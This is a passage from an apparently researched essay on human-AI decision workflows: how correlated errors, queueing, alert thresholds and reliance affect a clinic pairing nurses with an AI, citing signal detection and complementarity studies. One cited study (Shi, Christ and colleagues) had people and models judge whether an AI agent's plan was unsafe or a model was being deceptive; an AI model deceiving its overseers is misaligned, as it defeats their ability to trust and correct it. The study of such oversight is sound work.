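Many steps pass on a result that is slightly off rather than simply right or wrong, and the next step adds its own deviation. Suppose the photograph, the AI and the nurse each shift the estimate of how advanced a patient's disease is, and that each shift follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the clinic allows up to 3 units in either direction, both at each step and in the final estimate, each step exceeds its limit in 0.27% of cases.

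The final deviation is the sum of the three shifts, X₁ + X₂ + X₃. Its variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is

Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + Var(X₃) + 2Cov(X₁, X₂) + 2Cov(X₁, X₃) + 2Cov(X₂, X₃).

The covariance of two shifts, Cov, is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the shifts are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.73. The sum then exceeds 3 units in about 8% of cases, roughly 30 times as often as a single step does. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances add 3 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 2.45, and the sum exceeds 3 units in about 22% of cases.

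| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation of the sum | Cases beyond ±3 | Limit each step would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.22 | 1.4% | ±2.45 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 8.3% | ±1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 22% | ±1.22 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 32% | ±1.00 |

The last column gives the limit that every step must meet, as reliably as it now meets ±3, to keep the final estimate within ±3 in all but 0.27% of cases. That limit depends on the correlation, so a clinic that doesn't know the correlation can only guess which row applies.

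Independent shifts partly cancel, because one step sometimes pushes the estimate up while another pushes it down, so three steps produce a standard deviation of 1.73 rather than 3. Shifts that tend to go in the same direction cancel less. For example, a cataract can cloud the photograph and lead both the AI and the nurse to underestimate the disease. Shifts cancel most when one step tends to push against another, as when a nurse has learned that the AI scores dark photographs too high and lowers those scores.

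When every step is biased in the same direction, the biases add up without cancelling. Suppose each step is also half a unit too high on average. A single step now exceeds its limit in 0.64% of cases, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.27% without bias in an ordinary acceptance test. The three biases together shift the final estimate by 1.5 units, which puts it out of limits in about 20% of cases even if the shifts are otherwise independent. Over 12 steps, a shared bias grows twelvefold, while independent variation grows only about 3.5 times (the square root of 12). In a long workflow, small biases that pass each component's test can therefore matter more than random variation that looks much worse.

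These sums apply only while each step passes a number to the next. Once a threshold turns that number into a yes or a no, a deviation either changes the decision or has no further effect.

### A second pair of eyes

Organisations often add a check because they expect it to catch what the existing one misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI can make work safer in this way. The essay responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's makers considered current models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that the models would be working alongside people, who also miss hazards, especially when tired or focused on something else. The useful measure is how often the person and the AI miss the same hazard.

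In Radpour's main example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, so adding the AI cuts missed hazards by more than two thirds. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. For two checks with miss rates q₁ and q₂ and a correlation φ between their errors, the general formula is

share missed by both = q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

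With a correlation of 0.4, the second term adds 7.3 points, so about 13% of hazards are missed by both the person and the AI. The AI misses two thirds of the hazards that the person missed, although it misses only 30% overall. Adding it therefore reduces the share of missed hazards by 7 points instead of 14. The table applies the same correlation to Radpour's three scenarios.

| Scenario | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation 0.4 |
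|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 13.3% |
| Rested person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 15.8% |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 24.2% |

Radpour's conclusion still holds, but less strongly. The AI still reduces missed hazards in every row, and it helps most when the person is tired. There is also reason to expect less correlation on the night shift, since lapses of attention can fall on easy cases that an AI would catch. But the gain for a rested person with a weak AI shrinks from 12 points to about 4, which may not justify the false alarms.

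The calculation also assumes that people act whenever the AI is right, and Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on this assumption. If the person in the main example acts on only 70% of the AI's correct warnings, the workflow misses 10.2% of hazards if errors are independent and 15.3% if their correlation is 0.4.

It is therefore better for errors to fall on the same few patients when every step must succeed, but on different patients when either of two checks can save them.

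### Do people and AI miss the same cases?

The best test so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5% of questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0% of questions, but both were wrong on 22.0%. The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41, close to the value in the table above, compared with 0.60 between two different models.

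*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found less overlap between people and AI. Its 136 participants and four AI models judged whether photographs of the kind used in legal disputes were real or AI-generated. The correlation between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. Part of the difference from the groups of three in the other study may arise because most images had only a few human judgements, and random mistakes by individuals lower a correlation. Correlations between the models were higher, at 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same fake image 38.8% of the time, compared with 9.9% expected for four independent detectors. Using a second AI to check the first helps much less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates.

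Both studies used difficult material, and neither used professionals working on their own cases. The correlation of 0.4 is a reasonable starting assumption, but a clinic's figure could be quite different. The correlation also tends to rise when people see the AI's answer before deciding.

Two checkers' errors can coincide even when the checkers don't influence each other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a fifth of patients are hard cases. The nurse misses the disease in 10% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and the AI misses it in 20% and 70%. Their overall miss rates are again 20% and 30%. Within each group their errors are independent, so both miss the disease in 2% of easy cases and 42% of hard ones. Across all patients, both miss it in 10% of cases, which is more than the 6% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

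Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that software engineers met this problem decades ago. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that such versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

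Breast screening shows a milder form of shared difficulty. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every image. The better model found 83% of the cancers that both radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening, and 90% of the rest. So the cancers that were hard for radiologists were somewhat harder for the AI too. The 83% figure doesn't show how many the AI would have caught at the earlier screening. The AI also did well on cancers that experts could not see on the earlier images even in hindsight, which suggests that it was reading the later images.

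Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues invent an audit of 1,000 cases in which doctors are wrong in 9.5%, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, about half as often. By the formula above, a correlation of only 0.10 produces this difference. At the same error rates, a correlation of 0.4 would raise joint errors to 3.8%, more than five times the independent figure. They invented the example because, to their knowledge, no hospital or clinic that uses such a tool has published these counts for its own cases.

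A second check also adds false alarms, which Radpour treats as a minor nuisance. If two independent checks each flag 10% of harmless cases, and either flag triggers action, 19% of harmless cases will lead to action. In the photograph study, the AI models never called a real image fake, but people did so 35.8% of the time. Adding a person's check to the AI's would catch more fakes but also cast doubt on more than a third of the real images.

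An alarm from either check is enough when the task is to spot hazards, but when the two checks answer a question differently, somebody has to choose between them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than the better of the person and the model achieved alone.

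### Waiting time

A workflow can also produce the right result too late. Component tests usually record the average time per case, but the length of a queue depends on how uneven those times are as well. Kingman's approximation, which dates from 1961, gives the average wait before work on a case begins:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × average time per case.

The load ρ is the share of time that staff are busy. cₐ² measures how irregularly cases arrive, and cₛ² measures how much working time differs from case to case. Both are squared coefficients of variation, which means the variance divided by the square of the mean.

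Suppose a nurse spends 10 minutes on an average case and is busy 90% of the time, and both squared coefficients are 1. The average wait is 9 × 1 × 10 = 90 minutes. If cₛ² rises to 3 while the average handling time and arrivals stay the same, the average wait doubles to 180 minutes. cₛ² would rise this much if nine cases in ten took a little over 4 minutes and the tenth took about 62. Most cases would then be handled faster than before, and a report on average handling time would show no change.

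The damage depends heavily on slack, the share of time when staff are free.

| Load | Average wait, cₛ² = 1 | Average wait, cₛ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 380 minutes |

At 60% load, the more uneven times add a quarter of an hour, which a clinic might never notice. At 95%, they add more than three hours. Spare time lets one slow case finish before the next patients arrive, though it looks like waste in a staffing budget. Irregular arrivals cause the same delays as irregular working times, so a clinic that books patients evenly can tolerate more variation from its AI.

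### When AI makes the typical case faster

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this kind of mathematics to model work in which an AI writes a first draft and a person reviews it. Some errors escape the review and come back later as extra work for the same team. The average human time per case is then

review time + chance that an error escapes × average time to put it right.

In their example, doing a case by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. With the AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back and need about 2 hours and 20 minutes more. The average is 51 minutes, so the AI saves 9 minutes of human time per case. But the times vary much more, with the squared coefficient of variation rising from 0.10 to 1.25.

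When a new case arrives every two hours on average, the wait is about 42 minutes with the AI and 33 minutes without it. The longer wait almost exactly cancels out the time saved on the work itself. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive an hour, a rate at which staff working by hand would be busy 76% of the time. Above that rate, freeing up staff time shortens the wait more than keeping the time per case consistent does. An organisation that tries the AI in a quiet month could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that tries it in a busy month.

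If more cases arrive than people can do by hand, the queue keeps growing. The AI can stop that growth only by reducing the total human time per case, including review and rework. A draft produced in seconds doesn't help if checking and correcting it takes longer than doing the case from scratch. Enough cases must also go through the AI. In the example, if 1.1 cases arrived an hour, at least 61% of them would have to go through the AI. At 1.2 cases an hour, the queue would keep growing even if all of them did.

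These numbers illustrate a model and do not come from a real organisation. The model treats the whole team as one worker with a single queue, but an AI may relieve junior staff and overload the senior people who review its work. An organisation can check the main condition from its own records if it counts the time spent on cases that come back. If another department or the customer makes the corrections, the AI will appear to save more time than it does.

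Delays can in turn cause errors. In the model, a reviewer decides whether to check a draft by weighing the risk of an error against the time the check takes from everyone waiting. As the queue grows, each check delays more people, so it makes sense to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of cases, one of which contains more risky drafts. With the ordinary mix, the reviewer skips any draft with less than an 11% chance of being wrong. With the riskier mix, that threshold rises to 33% because the extra review and rework have lengthened the queue. This happens even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting of the AI. If similar pressure lowered the share of errors caught by the clinic's checks from 80% to 50%, the three-step workflow would be right for 88.6% of patients instead of 92.0%.

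## Why does tuning each part separately not give the best combination?

A clinic can usually adjust the components of its workflow, for example by changing the score at which the AI raises an alert, buying a more accurate AI, or training its nurses to refer patients more readily. The best setting for one component often depends on what the others do, so if the clinic optimises each component in its own test and then combines them, the workflow can perform much worse than it needs to.

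### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes decisions made on uncertain evidence. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with an early application to human perception, the radar operators of the Second World War. In the eye clinic, an alert is a hit if the patient has the disease and a false alarm if the patient is healthy. A miss is a patient with the disease who gets no alert. The hit rate is the share of patients with the disease who get an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients who get one.

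Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. To judge how well an AI separates real from harmless cases regardless of its threshold, researchers use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores of real and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a d′ of 5 is almost perfect. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together, so all three can be compared on one scale.

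### The best threshold for the pair

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied the theory to factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alert and a person then examines the evidence and decides whether the alert is right. Their model treats the monitor and the person as two noisy channels carrying information about the same process. The noise in the two channels is partly correlated, as when a cataract misleads both the AI and the nurse.

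Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the automated monitor the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and its human operator as a pair. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring, and designers could improve it a lot by choosing a threshold to suit the operator's workload.

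Suppose the clinic screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. Staff have time to check 300 alerts. They pick alerts at random and recognise the disease whenever they check a real case. The table shows one AI, with a d′ of about 2.9, at six thresholds from lowest to highest.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | AI's own errors (misses + false alarms) | Real cases staff find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
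| 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 995 | 26 |
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 505 | 46 |
| 85% | 3% | 382 | 312 | 67 |
| 80% | 2% | 278 | 218 | 80 |
| 72% | 1% | 171 | 127 | 72 |
| 45% | 0.12% | 57 | 67 | 45 |

At the lowest threshold, the AI flags 95 of the 100 real cases, along with 990 false alarms. Staff check only 28% of the alerts and find about 26 real cases. At a threshold with an 80% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, staff can check every alert and find 80 real cases.

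A developer testing the AI alone could easily choose the first row to miss the least disease, or the last row to make the fewest errors in total. The clinic does best in between, where the alerts just fill the time staff have to check them. If it hired enough staff to check 1,100 alerts, the first row would become the best of the six. The right threshold therefore depends on the clinic's staffing, which the company selling the AI doesn't know.

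The example depends on staff picking alerts at random. If they could sort the alerts and check the 300 with the highest scores, they would find about 81 real cases even at the lowest threshold. An organisation may therefore do better to show staff the scores than to search for the best threshold. But sorting works only when alerts can wait, so it would not help a pilot, who has to respond to collision warnings as they arrive.

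*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same problem for security analysts. The aim is to maximise the value of the attacks detected, minus the costs of false alarms and review, without producing more alerts than the analysts can handle. It also notes that reviewing more alerts can reduce the number of attacks detected. If the clinic's staff recognised only 90% of the real cases they checked, they would find 72 of the 80 flagged at the 2% threshold. Referring every flagged patient automatically would catch all 80, but would also send 198 healthy people to a specialist. The staff's check can remove false alarms, but it cannot increase the number of real cases found and may reduce it.

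Student pilots in a flight simulation did better when an alert produced more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), they had to keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an alert that was right 75% of the time. The alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in one experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots responded less readily to alerts, but their accuracy and performance on the cursor task improved.

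This seems to conflict with Sorkin and Woods, who, according to Wickens and Colcombe, found that the pair beats the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. The results probably differ because real events were common in the simulation. More than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so 72% of alerts were correct even at the low threshold, compared with only 9% at the clinic's lowest threshold. The pilots could also look at each aircraft as it appeared, whereas the clinic's staff run out of time.

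Correlation also limits how much a better AI can add. For two equally good monitors whose noise has correlation ρ, the best possible combination has a d′ √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of one monitor. If each has a d′ of 2, the pair can reach 2.83 when the noise is independent, 2.39 when the correlation is 0.4, and 2.11 when it is 0.8. Testing either monitor alone gives the same result in all three cases.

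### How efficiently do people use an automated aid?

These calculations describe the best that a pair could do. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to it. Across three experiments, 113 participants, mostly young adults, judged whether images of random dots were mainly orange or mainly blue. An automated aid, which participants knew was right 93% of the time, gave its answer before each image appeared. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

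Participants working alone were right about 84% of the time, with a d′ of roughly 2. The aid had a d′ of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time. If the two sets of errors are independent, the ideal combination has a d′ of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 and is right about 96% of the time. Participants using the aid were right about 90% of the time, which is better than they did alone but worse than if they had copied the aid's answer every time.

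The researchers compared these results with several rules for combining two judgements. A positive number in the table means the rule would have done better than the participants.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two scores, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Adjust one's own threshold by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
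| Always follow the better judge | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants' overall accuracy was close to that of the fourth rule, but their pattern of answers did not fit it. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people adjusted their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When half the images are orange and an aid that is right 93% of the time answers "orange", the odds that the image is orange are about 13 to 1. A person should then disagree only if their own evidence against orange is stronger than that. On average, participants moved their threshold about half as far as they should have. They also seemed to ignore the numbers showing the strength of the aid's evidence, since they did no better with them than without.

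A yes-or-no answer also gives people less to work with than a score. The technical supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation for an aid that answers only yes or no, with its threshold chosen to suit the pair:

best d′ for the pair ≈ √(dₚ² + dₐ² − 0.3dₚdₐ),

where dₚ and dₐ are the d′ of the person and the aid. With values of 2 and 3 the pair can reach about 3.35, compared with 3.6 if the aid passes on its full score and the person uses it properly.

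The gap between actual and ideal performance can widen as an aid becomes more reliable. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people used an aid almost perfectly when it was barely better than chance, and much less efficiently as it became more reliable. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their use of the aid enough when it improved or when they needed it more. If nurses behave the same way, a clinic that replaces a mediocre AI with an excellent one will gain less than it calculated.

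Studies of face matching, where someone decides whether two photographs show the same person, give similar results. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants improved when they saw an algorithm's answer, but on average remained less accurate than the algorithm. They left some of its errors uncorrected and overturned some of its correct decisions. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people working with an aid performed about as well as the least efficient rules predict.

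*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than people paired with an automated aid, so the difficulty is not simply that people combine judgements badly. These were short laboratory tasks, and a nurse who works with the same AI for a year may learn when to follow it. But the experiments show that a threshold chosen for an ideal user may be wrong for the actual user.

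### A theorem about combining two good judges

Even if careful training taught the nurse and the AI exactly how sure to be, agreeing to follow whichever was more confident would not be safe in every situation. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this is true of every arrangement of this kind.

The theorem concerns two or more agents, human or AI, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Every agent is calibrated, so when an agent gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes in exactly 90% of those cases, and the same holds for every other probability. An agent working alone answers yes above 0.5 and no below it. A collaboration rule turns all the agents' probabilities into one answer, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is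 at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible population of cases. This is a low standard, since complementarity requires being more accurate than the most accurate agent.

The theorem shows that a reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. If the chosen agent gives exactly 0.5, the rule may answer either way, but it must give the same answer every time. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent are unreliable by this definition.

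A population of 35 cases shows how following the more confident agent can fail.

| Cases | Truth | Nurse's rating | AI's rating | More confident rating gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | true | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes (right) |
| 2 | true | 0.4 | 0.4 | no (wrong) |
| 3 | false | 0.9 | 0.4 | yes (wrong) |
| 3 | false | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes (wrong) |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated. The nurse rates 30 cases at 0.9, of which 27 are true, and five cases at 0.4, of which two are true. The AI's totals are the same. Alone, each gets 30 of the 35 cases right. A rating of 0.9 is further from 0.5 than a rating of 0.4, so the combination answers yes in all six disagreements and is wrong every time. It gets only 27 of the 35 right, fewer than either agent alone.

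The nurse's rating of 0.9 is accurate across all the cases the nurse rates that way. It is not accurate for the subset of these that the AI rates at 0.4, which in this population are all false. Calibration reflects how often each agent is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other agent disagrees.

Requiring both agents to say yes would get 33 of 35 cases right here, but that rule fails in a population with the opposite pattern. Suppose 27 false cases get 0.1 from both agents, two false cases get 0.6 from both, and six true cases get 0.1 from one agent and 0.6 from the other. The agents are again calibrated, and each gets 30 right alone. The rule gives the wrong answer in all six disagreements and in the two cases that both agents rate 0.6, so the score is 27 again.

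The proof generalises this trick. If a rule does not always follow the same agent, for every agent there is some set of ratings at which the rule overrules that agent. Peng and colleagues build a population around such a set. They start with a core group of cases that all get those ratings, and they make the truth the opposite of the rule's answer, so the rule is wrong about the whole group. To keep the agents calibrated, they add one group of cases for each agent, in which the truth is the opposite of the truth in the core. That agent cannot tell the added group from the core, while all the others recognise it with certainty.

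An agent that agrees with the rule about the core is wrong there but right about everything else, so the rule cannot beat it. An agent that disagrees with the rule is right about the core and wrong only about its own added group. That group is never larger than the core, because a calibrated agent chooses the more common answer among the cases it cannot tell apart. The overruled agent's group is strictly smaller than the core, so that agent does better than the rule. The researchers build one such population for each agent and mix them in equal parts, and in this mixture the rule does worse than every agent.

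### The exception, and the theorem's limits

Following an agent that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always safe, because a calibrated agent is never wrong when it is certain. One agent can therefore make the ordinary decisions while the other only corrects obvious mistakes. In the clinic, the nurse might decide on referrals and the AI might step in only when a photograph plainly shows the wrong eye. Very high confidence is not enough, because an agent that gives 0.95 can be wrong in every case where following it would change the decision. It is also hard to show by testing that an agent is never wrong when certain. An AI that makes no mistakes in 300 cases it calls certain could still have an error rate of about 1%.

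Under the theorem, any real combination of people and AI fails in some population, but that population may look nothing like the clinic's patients. The theorem does not rule out complementarity between people and AI, or imply that combining them usually fails. It also does not cover a nurse who looks at the photograph again after seeing the AI's rating, because the rule receives only the probabilities.

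The result also depends on how we measure success. Peng and colleagues count right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and they do not settle whether the result holds for questions with more possible answers. If the workflow passes on a probability and we score it by average squared error, the average of the agents' ratings never scores worse than the least accurate agent. In the population of 35 cases, averaging lowers the squared error from 0.111 to 0.101, even though rounding the same averages to yes or no gives only 27 right answers.

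Since the theorem assumes calibrated agents, removing people's biases would not be enough to make a combination reliable. Peng and colleagues found that methods that do combine judgements successfully rely either on the judges' errors being independent or on data about how the judges behave together.

### What independence is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second independent judgement can add. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one flags a patient and the other's judgement is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%.

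But if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 0.4% of healthy patients get both flags, instead of 0.01%. A patient with two flags then has only about a 12% chance of having the disease. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent would be far too sure that the patient had the disease, even though neither the doctor's nor the AI's error rates had changed.

Amin and colleagues trace the overlap to shared evidence. In their model, a person and an AI each report the average of the pieces of evidence they have seen. Suppose a nurse has 40 equally useful pieces and the clinic can buy one of two AI systems. The first uses 50 pieces, 30 of which the nurse already has. The second uses only 20, all of them new to the nurse. The first AI is clearly better when tested alone. But if the nurse uses the AI's output perfectly, the first system adds the equivalent of about 14.5 pieces, while the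 second adds 20. Both have 20 new pieces, but the first averages them with pieces the nurse already has, and the nurse cannot fully separate them.

An AI can make an expert's judgement worse. Suppose it uses ten pieces of evidence, eight of which the nurse already has, and the nurse treats its output as independent. The nurse then counts those eight pieces twice, and the resulting judgement is only as precise as one based on about 38 pieces, instead of the 40 the nurse started with. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and it does the most harm when the overlap is large. In their model, advice from an AI whose evidence overlaps heavily with the expert's never helps, however capable the AI becomes, and once the AI is good enough it does better deciding alone.

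The errors of people and language models are hard to make independent because both learn from much of the same material. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

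They show mathematically why this matters when nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on the task. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's prediction has at least some known minimum relation to the truth, a cautious person can use it in a way that is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. When the full joint behaviour is known, however, any information the AI adds to the person's own can improve the prediction.

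### Choosing a design from joint data

Joint data show what the person decided, what the AI gave and what turned out to be true in each case. In the 35-case example, they would show that the cases where the two disagreed were always false and that the two cases both rated 0.4 were true. A rule based on these data would get all 35 right. But two cases are far too few to trust, and the clinic would need many examples of each combination of ratings before relying on such a rule.

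It is best to record people's confidence as well as their decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when a person gives only a choice of category, combining it with an AI's probabilities can preserve calibration with respect to the AI's information but not, in general, with respect to the person's.

Collecting the true answers is usually expensive. Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist who can get a model's forecasts for many experiments almost for free, but must run the experiments to check them. A clinic can cheaply run its AI on old photographs to see where the AI disagrees with the nurses' decisions, but the clinic needs confirmed diagnoses to know who was right.

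Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used data on people and AI together to design a whole workflow. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI's probability that each was true. For each probability x, the researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that participants judged correctly after seeing x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than that, letting the AI decide gives more correct answers.

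For example, suppose people are right 88% of the time when the AI gives a 95% probability, and 75% of the time when it gives 60%. The AI should then decide the first kind of case alone, and people should decide the second. The experiment produced a design like this, in which the AI handled the statements it was confident about and people handled the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements made almost no difference, because an uncertain AI adds little information. But when people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability helped significantly.

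The researchers then tested five designs in a second experiment. Their accuracy predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results, so they could compare designs without trying each one. They also found that people gave too little weight to the AI mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, rather than because they distrusted the AI. A clinic that responded by telling its nurses how accurate the AI is might therefore not address the main cause.

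The same measurements can show how the best design changes when the AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Without running a new experiment with people, Agarwal and colleagues combined their existing data on people with new ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that the best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it.

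## How do different people respond to the same AI advice?

Agarwal and colleagues could predict how well their designs would work because they knew how people responded, on average, to each probability the AI gave. An individual nurse may differ quite a lot from that average in reliance, which is how far an operator follows the AI's output, whether or not it is right. Given the same scores, one nurse may follow almost all of them while a colleague overrules a third, so the clinic's results depend on who is on duty.

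### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An operator can follow wrong advice (what researchers call over-reliance or misuse) or reject right advice (under-reliance or disuse). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as following right advice when the person's initial view was wrong, and ignoring wrong advice when their initial view was right.

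In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The other groups also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

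| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Every group would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

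Whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common depends on how you count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common. In the car experiment, participants also rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice (20.8% of all decisions versus 15.3%), but they received three times as much right advice as wrong advice. They rejected 28% of the right advice and followed 61% of the wrong advice, so they handled the AI's errors much worse than its correct answers.

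For a yes-or-no decision, the share of correct decisions is

ax + (1 − a)y,

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, x is the share of right advice that the operator follows, and y is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Between the simplest and the fullest display, x rose from 67.8% to 77.4% while y fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Participants followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy rose by 5 points because it was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, accuracy would have been about 56% with either display. A clinic that tests a new display on patients the AI handles well could therefore record an improvement that disappears with patients it handles badly.

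The drop in y is less certain than the rise in x, because participants saw fewer wrong verdicts than right ones. The differences between the four groups in how people handled wrong advice could be due to chance. The separate verdicts had the clearest effect, lowering the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that its two verdicts agreed, but seeing them disagree made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or disagreed. In ordinary use, agreement may well be a sign that the AI is right, but participants had no evidence that it was.

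### How advice turns separate errors into shared ones

Two nurses working without AI often make mistakes on different patients, so the second can catch many of the first one's errors. If both follow the same wrong AI score, they make the same mistake.

Suppose two nurses at a clinic assess the same patients, and each alone is wrong about 20% of them, independently of the other. They are then both wrong about the same 4% of patients. The clinic introduces an AI that is wrong about 10% of patients. With its help, each nurse is wrong about 70% of the patients the AI gets wrong, but only 10% of the rest. Each nurse's error rate falls to 16%, so both look better when tested separately. But the share of patients both nurses get wrong rises to 5.8%, with 4.9% from patients the AI gets wrong and 0.9% from the rest. If the clinic relies on a second nurse to catch the first one's mistakes, more patients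 will get a wrong result than before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

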